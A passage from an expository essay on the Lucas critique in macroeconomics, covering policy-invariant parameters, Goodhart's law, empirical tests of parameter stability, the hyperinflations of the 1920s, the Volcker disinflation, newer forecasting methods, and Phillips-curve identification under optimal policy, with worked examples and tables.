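Haavelmo distinguished autonomy from persistence. A relationship with hardly any autonomy can last for many years simply because nothing it depends on happens to change. Three decades later, Lucas needed this distinction to separate a good forecasting record from a reliable guide to policy. He added a specific reason to expect the underlying conditions to change. Unlike a car's engine, which stays the same when the driver plans a different route, firms alter their investment when the government plans a different tax policy, and economic theory can predict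 in which direction.

Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, follows the economists Leonid Hurwicz and Tjalling Koopmans in calling a relationship structural if it stays fixed when policy changes, so whether a relationship is structural depends on the policy change in question. Suppose a government is considering taxing a good for the first time. To predict the new price, it needs separate estimates of how buyers and sellers respond to prices. If the tax has existed for years and has often gone up and down for unrelated reasons, the government can instead rely on how the price changed with the tax in the past. That relationship is structural for another change in the tax, but it would not be if the government introduced rationing.

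Economists did not find this distinction easy. In a discussion printed in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, Haavelmo suggested that the link between the past and "a new economic regime" might be a parameter rather than the expected value of one variable given another. Another participant found this unclear because he thought an equation containing the parameter could only be meant to give that expected value. The two can differ because the average quantity people bought at each price in the past reflects the behaviour of both buyers and sellers, while the buyers' own sensitivity to price may stay the same in a new regime where sellers behave differently.

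### The remedy and the comparison with Goodhart's law

Lucas's remedy is to estimate only numbers that have a good chance of staying the same when the policy rule changes, which economists call **policy-invariant parameters** or, more loosely, deep parameters. In outline, the economist has to

1. write down people's tastes, the technology that firms use and the constraints they all face,
2. work out the best decisions under the policy rule that was in force when the data were collected,
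3. find the tastes and technology that make these decisions fit the data,
4. put in the new policy rule and work out the best decisions again.

In the tax credit example, the policy-invariant parameters are how much a machine can produce, how fast it wears out and how strongly customers respond to the price of the product. The probabilities p and q describe the policy. An economist who has estimated the policy-invariant parameters from past data can insert any values of p and q, including those of a credit that no government has tried.

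The second and fourth steps require an assumption about expectations, and Lucas used rational expectations. Sargent (2008) describes the result as a model in which everyone shares the same beliefs about probabilities. Under this assumption, the numbers in the firms' investment equation depend on those in the government's tax rule, so an economist who changes the tax rule has to change the investment equation to match.

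The critique also limits which policies economists can evaluate. If a government adopts a rule that people have discussed and understood, economists can assume that people know it and calculate their response. Economists cannot forecast the response to a series of unexplained decisions, because people will work out the pattern slowly or not at all. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond must take them "into their confidence", and he was pleased that this fitted a preference for democratic decisions.

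Lucas accepted that officials using their own judgement might do better than any rule, but he argued that no evidence could establish this for economists in advance. He also seems to have assumed that people will understand a rule once the government has explained it. This is doubtful, because people may not pay attention. American households learned much less about the Federal Reserve's target than about inflation itself.

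Goodhart made his remark in Sydney in 1975, when economists had already been discussing Lucas's paper for two years. Both men warned against relying on past relationships, but Lucas's argument is close to a theorem, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to find fault with a premise. Goodhart was generalising from experience, and cases such as the fairly stable Swiss demand for money count directly against his claim.

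Goodhart expected a relationship to collapse once policymakers used it for control, while Lucas expected it to change, which can make a policy more powerful. In the middle row of the tax credit table, firms respond 4.5 times as strongly as past estimates suggest. A government guided only by Goodhart's law would expect a weak response and might make the credit far too large.

But Goodhart's law covers cases that Lucas's remedy handles badly. To follow the four steps, an economist has to list people's options in advance. In the case of the bill leak under the corset, an economist could have included the market in guaranteed bills in a model, but only by guessing that it would matter. Goodhart's law is a warning that people may find such options, though it does not predict which ones.

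### Are the deep parameters really fixed?

The remedy fails if tastes and technology also change with policy. Haavelmo had seen this difficulty and called autonomy a "highly relative" concept, because a deeper theory might explain any set of relationships that economists treat as basic. He thought choosing these relationships well was an art that required factual knowledge.

Lucas's own example assumes that machines always cost the same and wear out at 15% a year, but a temporary tax credit could change both. If many firms buy at once to get the credit, the makers of machines will probably raise their prices and keep part of the subsidy. In years without a credit, firms may repair old machines and wait, so equipment would last longer. An economist could account for both effects by modelling the machine makers and the decision to repair, but that model would have its own fixed numbers, which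 might depend on something else.

The time firms wait between price changes is another example, because in the model of Ball and colleagues it shortens as inflation rises. An economist who estimated this interval during a period of stable prices, and then treated it as fixed regardless of inflation, would repeat the mistake Lucas criticised.

In *The Lucas Critique Revisited*, the economic blogger David Glasner (2013) argues that the behaviour of individual buyers and sellers depends on the state of the whole economy just as much as the economy depends on them, so neither is more fundamental. He notes that Lucas's Phillips curve example has only one good, traded in many places, which rules out by assumption any effect of a boom in one market on demand in another. He compares proving a general claim from such an example to showing that one triangle has equal sides and concluding that all triangles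 do.

Glasner is right that the example can't establish a general result about inflation and output. But Lucas needed it only to show that a stable statistical relationship can mislead policymakers, and one example is enough for that. The objection is a bigger problem for the remedy than for the critique, because it means that "deep" is a matter of degree. A reader who replied to Glasner quoted a later defence by Lucas, that "it seems reasonable to hope that neither tastes nor technology vary systematically". This modest claim may be enough for many purposes. The parameters only have to stay stable under the change that the government is considering, and a two-year tax credit is unlikely to change how much people dislike work.

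Even if the parameters are fixed, economists may be unable to estimate them. Sims gives the example of a firm that has to hire a year before it produces. Demand for its product varies unpredictably around a constant average, so its best forecast is always that average and it always hires the same number of people. The data therefore do not show how it would respond to an expected rise in demand, which a new policy might bring. Theory can sometimes provide a substitute for the missing data. A tax credit affects a firm in much the same way as a lower price for machines, so economists might learn how firms would respond to an expected credit from how they responded to past price changes they saw coming. Without such a substitute, economists cannot carry out the third step of the remedy.

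### Changing the rule or following it

By the early 1980s many economists thought Lucas's critique was decisive. Sims (1982), in *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, reported that among academic macroeconomists the conventional methods had "not just been attacked, they have been discredited". But governments and central banks kept using them, and Sims had already given a reason why this might be sensible.

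Sims agreed that nobody can choose rationally between policy rules with a model that leaves out how expectations form. But he thought officials seldom choose between rules. They usually already have an objective that the public broadly understands, and are trying to work out what it requires this quarter.

Suppose everyone knows that a central bank aims to keep prices steady. A full statement of its rule would have to specify a response to every kind of shock, and it would change whenever the bank learned something new about the economy. Announcing the aim once is much simpler. Each quarter, the bank can then compare the projected results of a few interest rates and pick the one that keeps prices steadiest. People already expect it to do this, and the past data come from the same rule, so the relationships in those data should still hold.

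In Lucas's equations, the bank is choosing x while λ stays the same, so θ(λ) stays the same too. This answer is good but incomplete, and it explains how a model that fails Lucas's test can still be useful. But it is hard to tell whether a particular decision follows the old rule, because officials may think they are carrying on as before while investors see the start of a new one.

Leeper and Zha (2003) proposed checking whether the Lucas critique is likely to matter for a planned policy by comparing the policy's direct effects with the usual variation in the past. If the effects are unusually large, people may revise their beliefs about the policy rule, and a model based on past data is likely to forecast poorly. If the effects are within the normal range, the policy is what Leeper and Zha call "modest", and people have little reason to think that anything has changed. They found that many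 moves the Federal Reserve might routinely consider at its policy meetings are modest but still large enough to affect the forecast.

A gradual change can pass a test of this kind at every step. American inflation built up over several years in the 1960s, and few of the decisions behind it may have looked unusual when officials made them. Together they amounted to a different policy, and people eventually adjusted their expectations to it. Sims also acknowledged work by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showing that a government can end up with a very bad result if it picks the path that looks best each period and ignores the effect on expectations.

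### What people would have to know

Rational expectations began as a theory about prices in a single market, which John Muth proposed in 1961. In his model, producers have to decide how much to make before they know the price. Suppose that farmers grow 10 tonnes of a crop for every pound they expect to get per tonne, and that customers buy 100 tonnes minus 10 for every pound of the price. If the farmers all expect £6, they grow 60 tonnes and the price turns out to be £4. If they expect £4, they grow 40 tonnes and the price is £6. Only an expectation of £5 is correct. Muth assumed that farmers would expect this price, at least on average once bad weather and other shocks are included.

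Farmers might well arrive at £5 through experience. Moll (2024), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, argues that the assumption of rational expectations becomes implausible in many modern models, where households differ in income and wealth. In these models, the interest rate depends on how much every household wants to save, and therefore on how income and wealth are distributed across the population. A family deciding on a mortgage cares only about the interest rate, but to forecast it rationally, they would have to forecast the entire distribution. An economist might need 100,000 numbers to describe that distribution on a computer, just to predict two prices, the wage and the interest rate. The best available methods struggle with this calculation, and Moll finds it hard to believe that ordinary families do it.

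Defenders of the remedy can point out that Lucas denied crediting people with "unnatural powers" of discovering the government's true policy. He claimed only that economists can predict people's responses when they and the people share the same view of what is going on, and he accepted that in many periods they would not. Some policies are also much easier to understand than others. In the tax credit example, a firm needs to know two probabilities, which its accountant could probably estimate after a few cycles.

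Sargent defends rational expectations on the grounds that people can be wrong in endless ways, so an economist who drops the assumption can choose whatever beliefs make the model fit, and the model then explains nothing. Moll takes this objection seriously. He wants people in the models to forecast prices directly, for example from past prices, but he sets three conditions for any replacement. It should make the models easier to solve, agree with the evidence on what people actually expect, and let beliefs respond to changes in policy. The last condition rules out putting households' survey answers into a model as fixed beliefs. The households gave those answers under the old policy, so the Lucas critique would apply to them as well. Moll thinks models of learning are promising, but he says he does not know the solution.

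These objections are much stronger against the remedy than against the critique. Lucas's warning holds as long as people's beliefs change with policy at all, even if those beliefs are mistaken or slow to change. Suppose that in the middle row of the tax credit table, firms have not yet noticed that the credit never lasts more than a year, and think it has an even chance of continuing. Switching it on then lowers their yearly cost by $8.85, about three times the standard estimate. The estimate based on rational expectations is 4.5 times the standard one, so both are badly wrong.

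To do better, an economist would have to know how fast firms learn, and that speed may depend on policy. People seem to pay more attention to inflation when it is high, so a learning rate measured when inflation is low could be wrong once inflation rises.

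## How much the Lucas critique matters in practice

Lucas's argument gives economists a reason to expect people's behaviour to change with policy, but they can't use it to work out by how much. An adviser can still use a spending equation that shifts by 1%, but an investment equation that is wrong by a factor of 4.5 is a serious problem. To measure how large the shifts usually are, economists have compared periods when the same country had different policy rules.

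The usual test has two steps. Economists first look for a date when the policy rule changed, for example by estimating how strongly a central bank's interest rate responded to inflation in earlier and later years. They then check whether another equation, such as the demand for money or the Phillips curve, changed at about the same time. If only the rule changed, econometricians call the policy variable **super exogenous** for that equation, meaning that the equation keeps holding however the government sets the variable.

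Suppose households spent 60 cents of each extra dollar of income in a period when most tax cuts were permanent. The government then starts using temporary tax cuts to fight recessions. If Lucas is right, households should now spend less than 60 cents. An economist who still finds 60 cents has evidence against the critique, but only for this equation and this change. Vansteenberghe quotes the econometricians who defined super exogeneity in 1983 as writing that, as a claim about all possible changes, it "must remain a conjecture until refuted".

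Equations have passed this test surprisingly often. In *Pourquoi les données rejettent-elles la critique de Lucas ?*, Farmer accepted Carlo Favero and David Hendry's finding that the data reject the critique, and looked for a theory to explain why. A review of the published tests, *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000), concluded that support for Lucas disappears once economists discount models with a questionable specification. That conclusion depends a good deal on the reviewer's judgement of which specifications are questionable. The passes are also weak evidence against the critique unless the test can detect a real change.

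### Two theories that fit the same data

The test needs a change of policy because data from a single regime can't settle the question, however many years they cover. Sargent proved this in *The Observational Equivalence of Natural and Unnatural Rate Theories of Macroeconomics*, a 1975 working paper published in a journal the next year.

In a simple example, money growth is measured in percentage points above its usual rate, and people know that half of any deviation carries over to the following year. One economist thinks only surprises matter, and that output rises 2% above trend for each point by which money growth exceeds what people expected. Another thinks expectations play no part, and that output rises by 2% for each point of this year's money growth and falls by 1% for each point of last year's.

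| | Money growth last year | Expected this year | Actual this year | Output in the surprise theory | Output in the other theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing policy | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4% | 4% |
| New policy, known to everyone | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 2% |

In the first row, the surprise is 2 points, so the first theory puts output 4% above trend. The second theory gives 2 × 3 − 2, which is also 4%. The two theories give the same result in every other year of the existing policy, because expected money growth is always half of last year's. In the second row, the central bank keeps money growth permanently 2 points above the old rate. The first economist predicts no gain in output, while the second predicts a permanent gain of 2%.

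Sargent showed that economists can construct such a pair of models for almost any two variables in an economy with one unchanging policy rule. Both models leave exactly the same errors, so comparing how well they fit the data can't tell them apart. To choose between them, an economist has to find a change of policy and see which model still holds afterward.

In *Testing for Neutrality and Rationality*, Sargent reported tests he did with Salih Neftci of whether the link between money and output changed when monetary policy did. In quarterly American data, the rule for money growth appeared to change in 1965. If output had depended on past money growth in the same way before and after, the chance of a difference as large as the one they found was 0.2%. For the equation in which output depended on unexpected money growth, the chance was 6.2%, just above the usual 5% cut-off for rejecting stability.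 Monthly data from 1919 to 1940, with a change of policy after 1929, gave 0.8% and 7.6%. Both results favour the theory that only money surprises affect output, but it passed narrowly each time, and Sargent called the evidence "fragmentary and unspectacular".

### Whether the tests can detect a change

Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, asked why a critique that most economists thought important had found so little support in the data. He simulated a model economy in which a change of policy substantially alters people's behaviour, then applied the super-exogeneity test to the simulated data. In samples as small as those economists usually have, the test could not reliably detect the change. Earlier studies that used the test could therefore have found little support for the critique even if policy changes had altered behaviour.

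Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, ran a similar experiment and reached a different conclusion, which he kept in the version published in 2005. He thought Lindé's model matched actual economies poorly and that its policy rules, which set the money supply, had little to do with how the Federal Reserve behaved for much of the period. He instead used a model with coefficients estimated from American data, together with three published estimates of how the Federal Reserve's interest-rate rule had changed around 1980.

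The experiment had four steps:

1. Take a model in which people look ahead and know the policy rule.
2. Generate 30 years of quarterly data under the earlier rule, then 30 years under the later one.
3. Fit the kind of equations Lucas criticised, which explain output and inflation by their own past values, and test whether they changed between the two halves.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times for each combination of model and rules.

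The equations did change, because the model's households and firms adapted to the new rule. But the test typically detected a change in only about 6% of samples, hardly more than the 5% it would flag if nothing had changed, and the highest rate was 15.8%. When Rudebusch made the economy about twice as sensitive to interest rates, the highest rate rose to 45%, so the test still missed the change in more than half of the samples.

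These results seem to support Lindé's view of the test. But Rudebusch argued that the test detected little change because the equations changed little. Their average coefficients and their forecasts after a shock barely differed between rules. He also pointed out that similar tests have enough power to detect breaks in the Federal Reserve's rule and in several other models.

Small differences in coefficients can still matter a lot for long-run policy. The table uses averages Rudebusch reports for his strongly forward-looking model. The last column is calculated from the other two by dividing the effect of output on inflation by one minus the weight on past inflation.

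| Rule in force when the data arose | Total weight on past inflation | Effect on inflation of 1% extra output | Implied permanent rise in inflation if output stays 1% higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate, before 1980 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 2.5 points |
| First estimate, later years | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.0 point |
| Second estimate, later years | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.7 points |

An adviser with data from the first regime would estimate that extra output brings more than twice as much lasting inflation as an adviser with data from either of the other regimes would. All three estimates are wrong, because the model that generated the data has no lasting trade-off between output and inflation. Sargent found the same error in Gordon's test in 1971. Rudebusch's reassurance is fair for forecasts of the next year or two, but the differences he calls modest are large enough to mislead a policymaker choosing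 between long-run inflation rates.

His design also leaves out some of the changes most likely to matter. The estimated rules for the 1960s and 1970s raised interest rates by less than a point for each point of inflation. That would have made the model unstable, so he strengthened the response in two of the three pairs. He also left out the equations' constant terms, where a lower inflation target would show up, and acknowledged that this excluded an "obvious" effect of the kind Lucas described.

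### The models that were supposed to be stable

Lucas's followers built models from the decisions of households and firms so that the models would still hold when policy changed. In *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, Estrella and Fuhrer (1999) tested whether they did, using American data from 1966 to 1997. A journal published the paper in 2003.

They looked for changes in policy at three dates: October 1979, when the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker changed how it operated; 1982, when it largely changed back; and 1987, when Alan Greenspan took over. The evidence for a change in the Fed's rule was statistically significant only for 1979, and only in one of two tests, but they treated all three dates as possible breaks.

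They then compared a backward-looking model, which used past inflation and output, with two forward-looking ones. The second forward-looking model allowed shocks to persist from one quarter to the next. The table's last column gives the probability of finding such a large difference between the periods before and after the autumn of 1979 if the equations had not changed.

| Model | Correlation between forecast and actual inflation after 1979 | Probability if the equations were stable |
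|---|---|---|
| Backward-looking | 0.93 | 35% |
| Forward-looking | −0.90 | Practically zero |
| Forward-looking, persistent shocks | 0.64 | 0.15% |

The forward-looking models were designed to withstand the Lucas critique, but they failed the test that the supposedly vulnerable model passed. Estrella and Fuhrer explain that a forward-looking model can fail if it misdescribes what people want and the limits they face, or how they form expectations. In either case, its supposedly deep parameters absorb the error and change when policy does.

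The evidence is less one-sided than the table suggests. The simple forward-looking model fitted so badly that its inflation forecasts tended to move the wrong way, and it was rejected only because its constant terms changed. When the economists allowed for the small sample, the probability for the model with persistent shocks rose to 11%, which is not strong evidence of a break. When they searched for the most likely break date instead of fixing it in advance, the backward-looking model also failed, with a break in 1983 and a probability of about 2%.

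This evidence counts against Lucas's remedy more than his critique. An economist can't ensure that a model stays stable when policy changes just by giving its households and firms something to maximise. Estrella and Fuhrer recommend testing every model for stability before using it to advise on policy, whatever theory it is based on. That is sensible, though a test with as little power as the one Rudebusch used will pass many unstable models.

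### How four hyperinflations ended

If ordinary policy changes are too small for the tests to detect, drastic ones should be easier to see. In *The Ends of Four Big Inflations*, Sargent (1982) studied Austria, Hungary, Germany and Poland in the early 1920s, and called them "laboratories for the study of regime changes".

Sargent was arguing against the common view that American inflation at the time had a momentum of its own because people expected past inflation to continue. According to one widely cited estimate, each percentage point off the inflation rate would cost $220 billion of output, or almost 9% of a year's national income. Sargent thought this estimate assumed what Lucas had questioned. In his view, people expected inflation because the government kept running deficits and creating money. If the government changed that strategy in a way people could see and believe, they would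 change their expectations, and inflation could end much sooner and with less lost output.

A one-year deficit cut that everyone expects the government to reverse would not count as such a change. Sargent admitted that a temporary measure and a lasting change are hard to tell apart in practice, since historians see only what a government did and announced.

Austria is an example of what he had in mind. After the First World War, its government covered more than half its spending by printing money. Between March 1919 and August 1922 the quantity of banknotes grew by a factor of 288, and in August 1922 alone prices more than doubled. Late that month the League of Nations began serious talks about rescuing the country's finances, and in October Austria signed agreements that bound it to put its budget in order.

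| 1922 | Banknotes (billions of crowns) | Retail prices (January 1921 = 100) | Crowns per US dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 786 | 4,830 | 42,350 |
| August | 1,353 | 11,046 | 77,300 |
| September | 2,278 | 20,090 | 74,210 |
| October | 2,971 | 18,567 | 73,550 |
| December | 4,080 | 17,409 | 70,925 |

The Austrian crown stopped falling before Austria had signed any agreement, and prices stopped rising a month later. Yet the number of banknotes tripled between August and December. An economist who relied on the earlier link between banknotes and prices would have forecast another surge in prices. In the identity M × V = P × Y, velocity (V) collapsed because people no longer had to get rid of their crowns before the currency lost its value.

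Ending inflation was still painful. *Hyperinflation after the First World War in Central Europe* (James, 2024) describes substantial recession and unemployment, and cites the economist Elmus Wicker's criticism of Sargent for making stabilisation look almost painless. Unemployment peaked at nearly 13% in Poland, at 12% or more in Hungary and at 7% in Austria. *Stopping Hyperinflations Past and Present* (Dornbusch and Fischer, 1986) found that governments cut their deficits significantly in the stabilisations it studied but did not always eliminate them, so the break in budget policy was sometimes incomplete.

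Even so, the momentum view fits these episodes badly. Austrian retail prices rose about 110-fold between January 1921 and August 1922, or roughly 1,850% a year. If lowering inflation by one point meant losing anything like 9% of a year's income, no country could have stopped inflation that high. The old relationships between money, prices and output clearly did not hold after the regime changed.

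The same outcome is much less certain at 10% inflation. When prices double in a month, nobody can sensibly sign a three-year pay deal in crowns, so few old contracts are left to keep wages rising after policy changes. The United States had a great many such contracts in force in 1980.

### The Volcker disinflation

The Federal Reserve's tightening from October 1979 was the closest American equivalent to these regime changes. The table gives annual averages from the official statistics.

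| Year | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 5.8% | 11.3% |
| 1980 | 7.1% | 13.5% |
| 1981 | 7.6% | 10.3% |
| 1982 | 9.7% | 6.2% |
| 1983 | 9.6% | 3.2% |
| 1984 | 7.5% | 4.3% |

Unemployment reached 10.8% at the end of 1982, the highest since the 1930s. If the natural rate was about 6%, the yearly excesses from 1980 to 1984 add up to 11.5 percentage points. With a natural rate of 7%, the total would be 6.5 points.

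In *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, a 1984 working paper, Blanchard examined whether two relationships shifted after the change in policy. He found little evidence that the new policy had directly affected the Phillips curve, at least until 1982. He did find substantial evidence of a direct effect on the term structure of interest rates, the relationship between the rates on short and long loans.

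The Lucas critique is likely to matter for long-term interest rates, because they depend on what investors expect short rates to be over the life of the loan. Suppose the short rate rises by 4 points. If investors expect half of the rise to remain after each year, the average short rate they expect over the next ten years goes up by about 0.8 points, and so, roughly, does the ten-year rate. If they expect 90% to remain, it goes up by about 2.6 points. An equation fitted while investors expected rises to fade quickly would therefore predict far too small a rise in long rates once they expected tight money to last.

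Bond investors can act on a new belief within minutes and lose money if they don't, while a union with two years left on its pay deal has to wait and may see no reason to follow the Federal Reserve's announcements anyway. The contrast Blanchard found could therefore mean that workers and firms doubted the new policy, or only that they were bound by old agreements. Either way, it suggests that after the same change of policy, the critique can matter a great deal in one market and very little in another.

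Economists who favour rational expectations can explain the recession by saying that people did not believe the policy at first. Sargent had written that the output lost in ending inflation would depend partly on how resolute and evident the government's commitment was. This may well be right, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because a small loss would count as proof that people believed the policy and a large one as proof that they did not. This makes it especially useful to have evidence about beliefs that does not come from the size of the recession, such as Blanchard's evidence on long-term interest rates.

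Keynesian economists argue instead that inflation came down because unemployment was high, much as the old Phillips curve implied. Like Blinder, they blame the curve's failure in the 1970s on oil and similar shocks rather than a change of policy. Blanchard's result for the years up to 1982 supports their view.

Estimates of how much unemployment it took to lower inflation depend on the starting date. Inflation fell by 9.2 points between 1980 and 1984. Assuming a natural unemployment rate of 6%, each point of that fall came with about 1.25 points of extra unemployment for a year. By a common rule of thumb, an extra point of unemployment goes with 2% to 3% less output, so the $220 billion estimate implied about 3 to 4.5 points. Measured from 1980, the pessimists overestimated the unemployment by a factor of at least two, as Sargent would have expected.

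But some of the inflation of 1980 came from the second oil shock and might have faded without a recession. In 1978, before that shock, inflation was 7.6%. From that level, inflation fell only 3.3 points, and each point took about 3.5 points of extra unemployment for a year, well within the pessimists' range. The true figure probably lies between the two estimates, since some of the oil shock had surely fed into pay deals by 1980. Economists' views of how much the critique mattered in this episode depend heavily on how much of the inflation they attribute to oil.

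### Forecasting despite the critique

Central banks have to set interest rates before this argument is settled. When deciding next quarter's rate, they can keep to what Leeper and Zha call modest interventions and continue using a model based on past data. A central bank that is considering a different rule for setting rates can't rely on this approach.

Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proposed a method for forecasting the effects of larger policy changes in 2023. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (Kitagawa and Martinalli, 2026) describes its forecasts as robust to the Lucas critique for a large class of linear models, provided that researchers can measure how the economy responds to several distinct policy shocks, including news about future policy as well as surprises today.

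The idea is that households and firms care about a policy rule because of the interest rates they expect it to produce. If researchers know how people responded to past news about interest rates at each horizon, they can combine those responses to imitate a rule that nobody has tried. For example, a central bank that usually raises its rate after an oil shock could use this method to estimate what would happen if it did not.

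| | Interest rate, this year | Interest rate, next year | Output, this year | Output, next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil shock under the present rule | +1 | +0.5 | −1.0% | −0.8% |
| Surprise rise this year only | +1 | 0 | −0.4% | −0.2% |
| News today of a rise next year | 0 | +1 | −0.2% | −0.4% |
| Oil shock with rates unchanged | 0 | 0 | −0.5% | −0.4% |

The last row is the first row minus the second row and half of the third. This cancels the expected rise in interest rates in both years, leaving the effect of the oil shock alone. A researcher who had measured only the surprise rise would have to imitate the new rule with a fresh surprise each year. The estimate for this year would be −0.6% instead of −0.5%, because it would leave out the extra spending by people who already know that rates will not rise next year.

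The method is an advance because it replaces a full model of tastes and technology with measurements, but it needs strong assumptions. Responses have to be roughly proportional, so that a rise of 2 points has about twice the effect of a rise of 1 point. The rule must also affect people only through the path of policy they expect. Lucas's potter violates this condition, because how she reads her own price depends on how erratic policy is, even when the path she expects is the same. Researchers also need a separate measured shock for each horizon that matters, and they rarely have more than a few.

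The economist Martin Beraja took another approach, which *A Note on the Identification Step* (Keränen, 2026) describes in three steps. The researcher estimates how the economy moves under the existing policy rule, imposes enough restrictions to determine the equations that describe private behaviour, and then solves those equations with a new rule. A restriction might be that the interest rate does not appear directly in the equation for inflation. Beraja realised that many models that fit the economy under the existing rule also give identical forecasts for the new one, so the researcher need not decide which model is true.

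However, the restrictions have to provide enough information, and Keränen found that in Beraja's own printed example they do not. Each equation there has twelve unknown coefficients and apparently twelve conditions, two of which exclude last period's interest rate and the current policy shock from the equation. The central bank carries over 0.6 of last period's rate, and its policy shocks last only one period, so a rate that was 1 point higher last period has exactly the same consequences as a policy shock of 0.6 today. Excluding one therefore excludes the other, which leaves eleven independent conditions for twelve unknowns.

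More than one set of equations then fits the data under the old rule, but their predictions under the new rule differ. This is a modern version of the problem Sargent raised in 1976. Keränen does not dispute the general method, and gives a calculation researchers can run beforehand to check whether their restrictions are sufficient.

Even a method that escapes the Lucas critique gives the central bank only estimates. Kitagawa and Martinalli ask how it should choose a policy when those estimates may be wrong. The usual practice is to treat the best estimate as true. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by 2 points, and its best estimate is that each point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points, with a standard error also of 0.5. If it treats the estimate as true, it raises the rate by 4 points. If it minimises the expected squared miss instead, it raises the rate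 by only 2 points. It then expects to lower inflation by only 1 point, but the expected squared miss is 2 instead of 4, because an error in the estimate has less effect on inflation when the rate change is smaller.

In simulations based on models of American monetary policy, a rule that allowed for uncertainty in this way almost always did better than the usual practice. The usual practice typically fell short of the best possible policy by almost eight times as much as the rule did when the central bank acted through a surprise each quarter, and by three times as much when the bank announced its path in advance.

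Kitagawa and Martinalli also applied both rules to the start of 2006, choosing interest rates for the next eight quarters from the data available at the time. When policy worked through surprises, rates under both rules were much higher than those the Federal Reserve set. But the Fed would have had to deliver large surprises for several quarters in a row, and investors would probably have noticed the pattern, so this was no longer a modest intervention. When the Fed instead announced its path, rates under the cautious rule rose moderately and then fell. Under the rule that took the estimates at face value, the path of rates differed in shape and even direction between the two cases.

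## How successful policy can hide a relationship that still holds

The tests of the Lucas critique looked for relationships that changed when policy did. A correlation can also disappear even though the relationship behind it still holds, because policy keeps cancelling its effects. Milton Friedman explained this with a thermostat. In the table, a thermostat holds a house at 20°C, and each unit of fuel adds 2 degrees to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures.

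| | Outdoor temperature | Fuel burned | Indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild day | 10°C | 5 units | 20°C |
| Cold day | 5°C | 7.5 units | 20°C |
| Very cold day | 0°C | 10 units | 20°C |

If a thermostat keeps a house at a constant temperature, indoor temperature doesn't vary with the amount of fuel burned, so someone who had never seen a boiler might conclude that burning fuel doesn't heat the house. If the thermostat were slightly slow, the house would be a little cool on the coldest days, when the boiler burns most, so burning fuel would seem to cool the house.

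Taken literally, Goodhart's law covers the thermostat, because a regularity has disappeared under pressure for control. But nobody has adapted, and an extra unit of fuel would still warm the house by 2 degrees. CLU CERF's *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, a commentary from a Californian university's forecasting centre, does not distinguish a relationship hidden by successful control from one that breaks because people adapt. In its hypothetical example, the price of anchovies predicts inflation. The Federal Reserve tightens policy whenever the price rises, which prevents the inflation, so the price stops predicting it. The commentary presents both this example and the failure of American money targets as cases of Goodhart's law.

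If people have moved their money into substitutes, the central bank should stop relying on the old monetary aggregate. But if anchovy prices have stopped predicting inflation only because the central bank responds to them, it should keep doing so.

A central bank could hide the effect of money in the same way, by creating more money whenever velocity fell. Total spending would then stay steady even as the money supply changed. In the 1970s spending and prices were far from steady, so such offsetting can't be the main reason the money equations failed.

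### A Phillips curve that slopes the wrong way

McLeay and Tenreyro (2020), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, applied this reasoning to inflation and output. In a simple version of their argument, the Phillips curve is

π = κx + u

where π is inflation relative to the target, x is the output gap and u is a cost-push shock. People expect inflation to be on target. The true slope, κ, is positive, because extra output raises inflation. The central bank can set x through its interest rate, and it wants to make

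π² + λx²

as small as possible, where λ is the weight it gives to keeping output steady. Its best choice follows in three steps:

1. Raising x slightly raises π by κ times as much, so the first term changes at the rate 2κπ and the second at the rate 2λx.
2. At the best choice these two effects cancel, so κπ + λx = 0.
3. The bank therefore sets x = −(κ/λ)π, which is the same as π = −(λ/κ)x.

Every observation lies on that last line, so a regression of inflation on the output gap gives a slope of −λ/κ. If κ is 0.5 and λ is 0.25, the true slope is +0.5 and the estimate is −0.5. With these values, a 1-point cost-push shock leads the bank to hold output 1% below its sustainable level, which lowers inflation by half a point but still leaves it half a point above target. An economist who plots such episodes will see high inflation whenever output is low. The estimate reflects how the bank weighs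 inflation against output, and the true slope affects it only through the ratio λ/κ.

Demand shocks would reveal the true slope, but they never show up in the data because the bank loses nothing by offsetting them completely. No real central bank manages this. If some demand shocks are not offset and are unrelated to the cost-push shocks, the estimate for the same κ and λ depends on how large those demand shocks are.

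| Typical size of the demand shocks that get through, compared with cost-push shocks | Estimated slope | True slope |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as large | 0.44 | 0.5 |
| Twice as large | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| The same size | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half as large | −0.30 | 0.5 |
| None get through | −0.50 | 0.5 |

As a central bank got better at its job, the Phillips curve in economists' data would flatten, disappear and then reverse, even though firms and workers were behaving exactly as before.

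The algebra shows only that this could happen, since McLeay and Tenreyro assume a Phillips curve. To find out whether it did happen, economists need changes in output that the central bank did not choose in response to cost-push shocks. Vansteenberghe describes the three approaches that McLeay and Tenreyro discuss. Economists can control for cost-push shocks, but they have to include every one that matters. They can look for movements in output that come purely from demand, but these may be too small to give a clear answer. Or they can compare regions, because a central bank with one interest rate can't offset a slump in a single region.

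### The flattening after the 1980s

American unemployment rose from below 5% in 2006–07 to 10% at the end of 2009, then fell below 4% in 2018–19. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, stayed between 1% and 2.5% for almost the whole period. Economists first asked why inflation had not fallen further when unemployment rose, then why it did not pick up as unemployment fell.

*The Slope of the Phillips Curve* (Hazell, Herreño and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a standard measure of how the relationship between inflation and unemployment changed. The measure relates the yearly change in inflation to the gap between unemployment and its natural rate. Between 1960 and 1983, each percentage point of unemployment above the natural rate went with a fall in inflation of 0.67 points a year. From 2000 to early 2019, the figure was 0.03.

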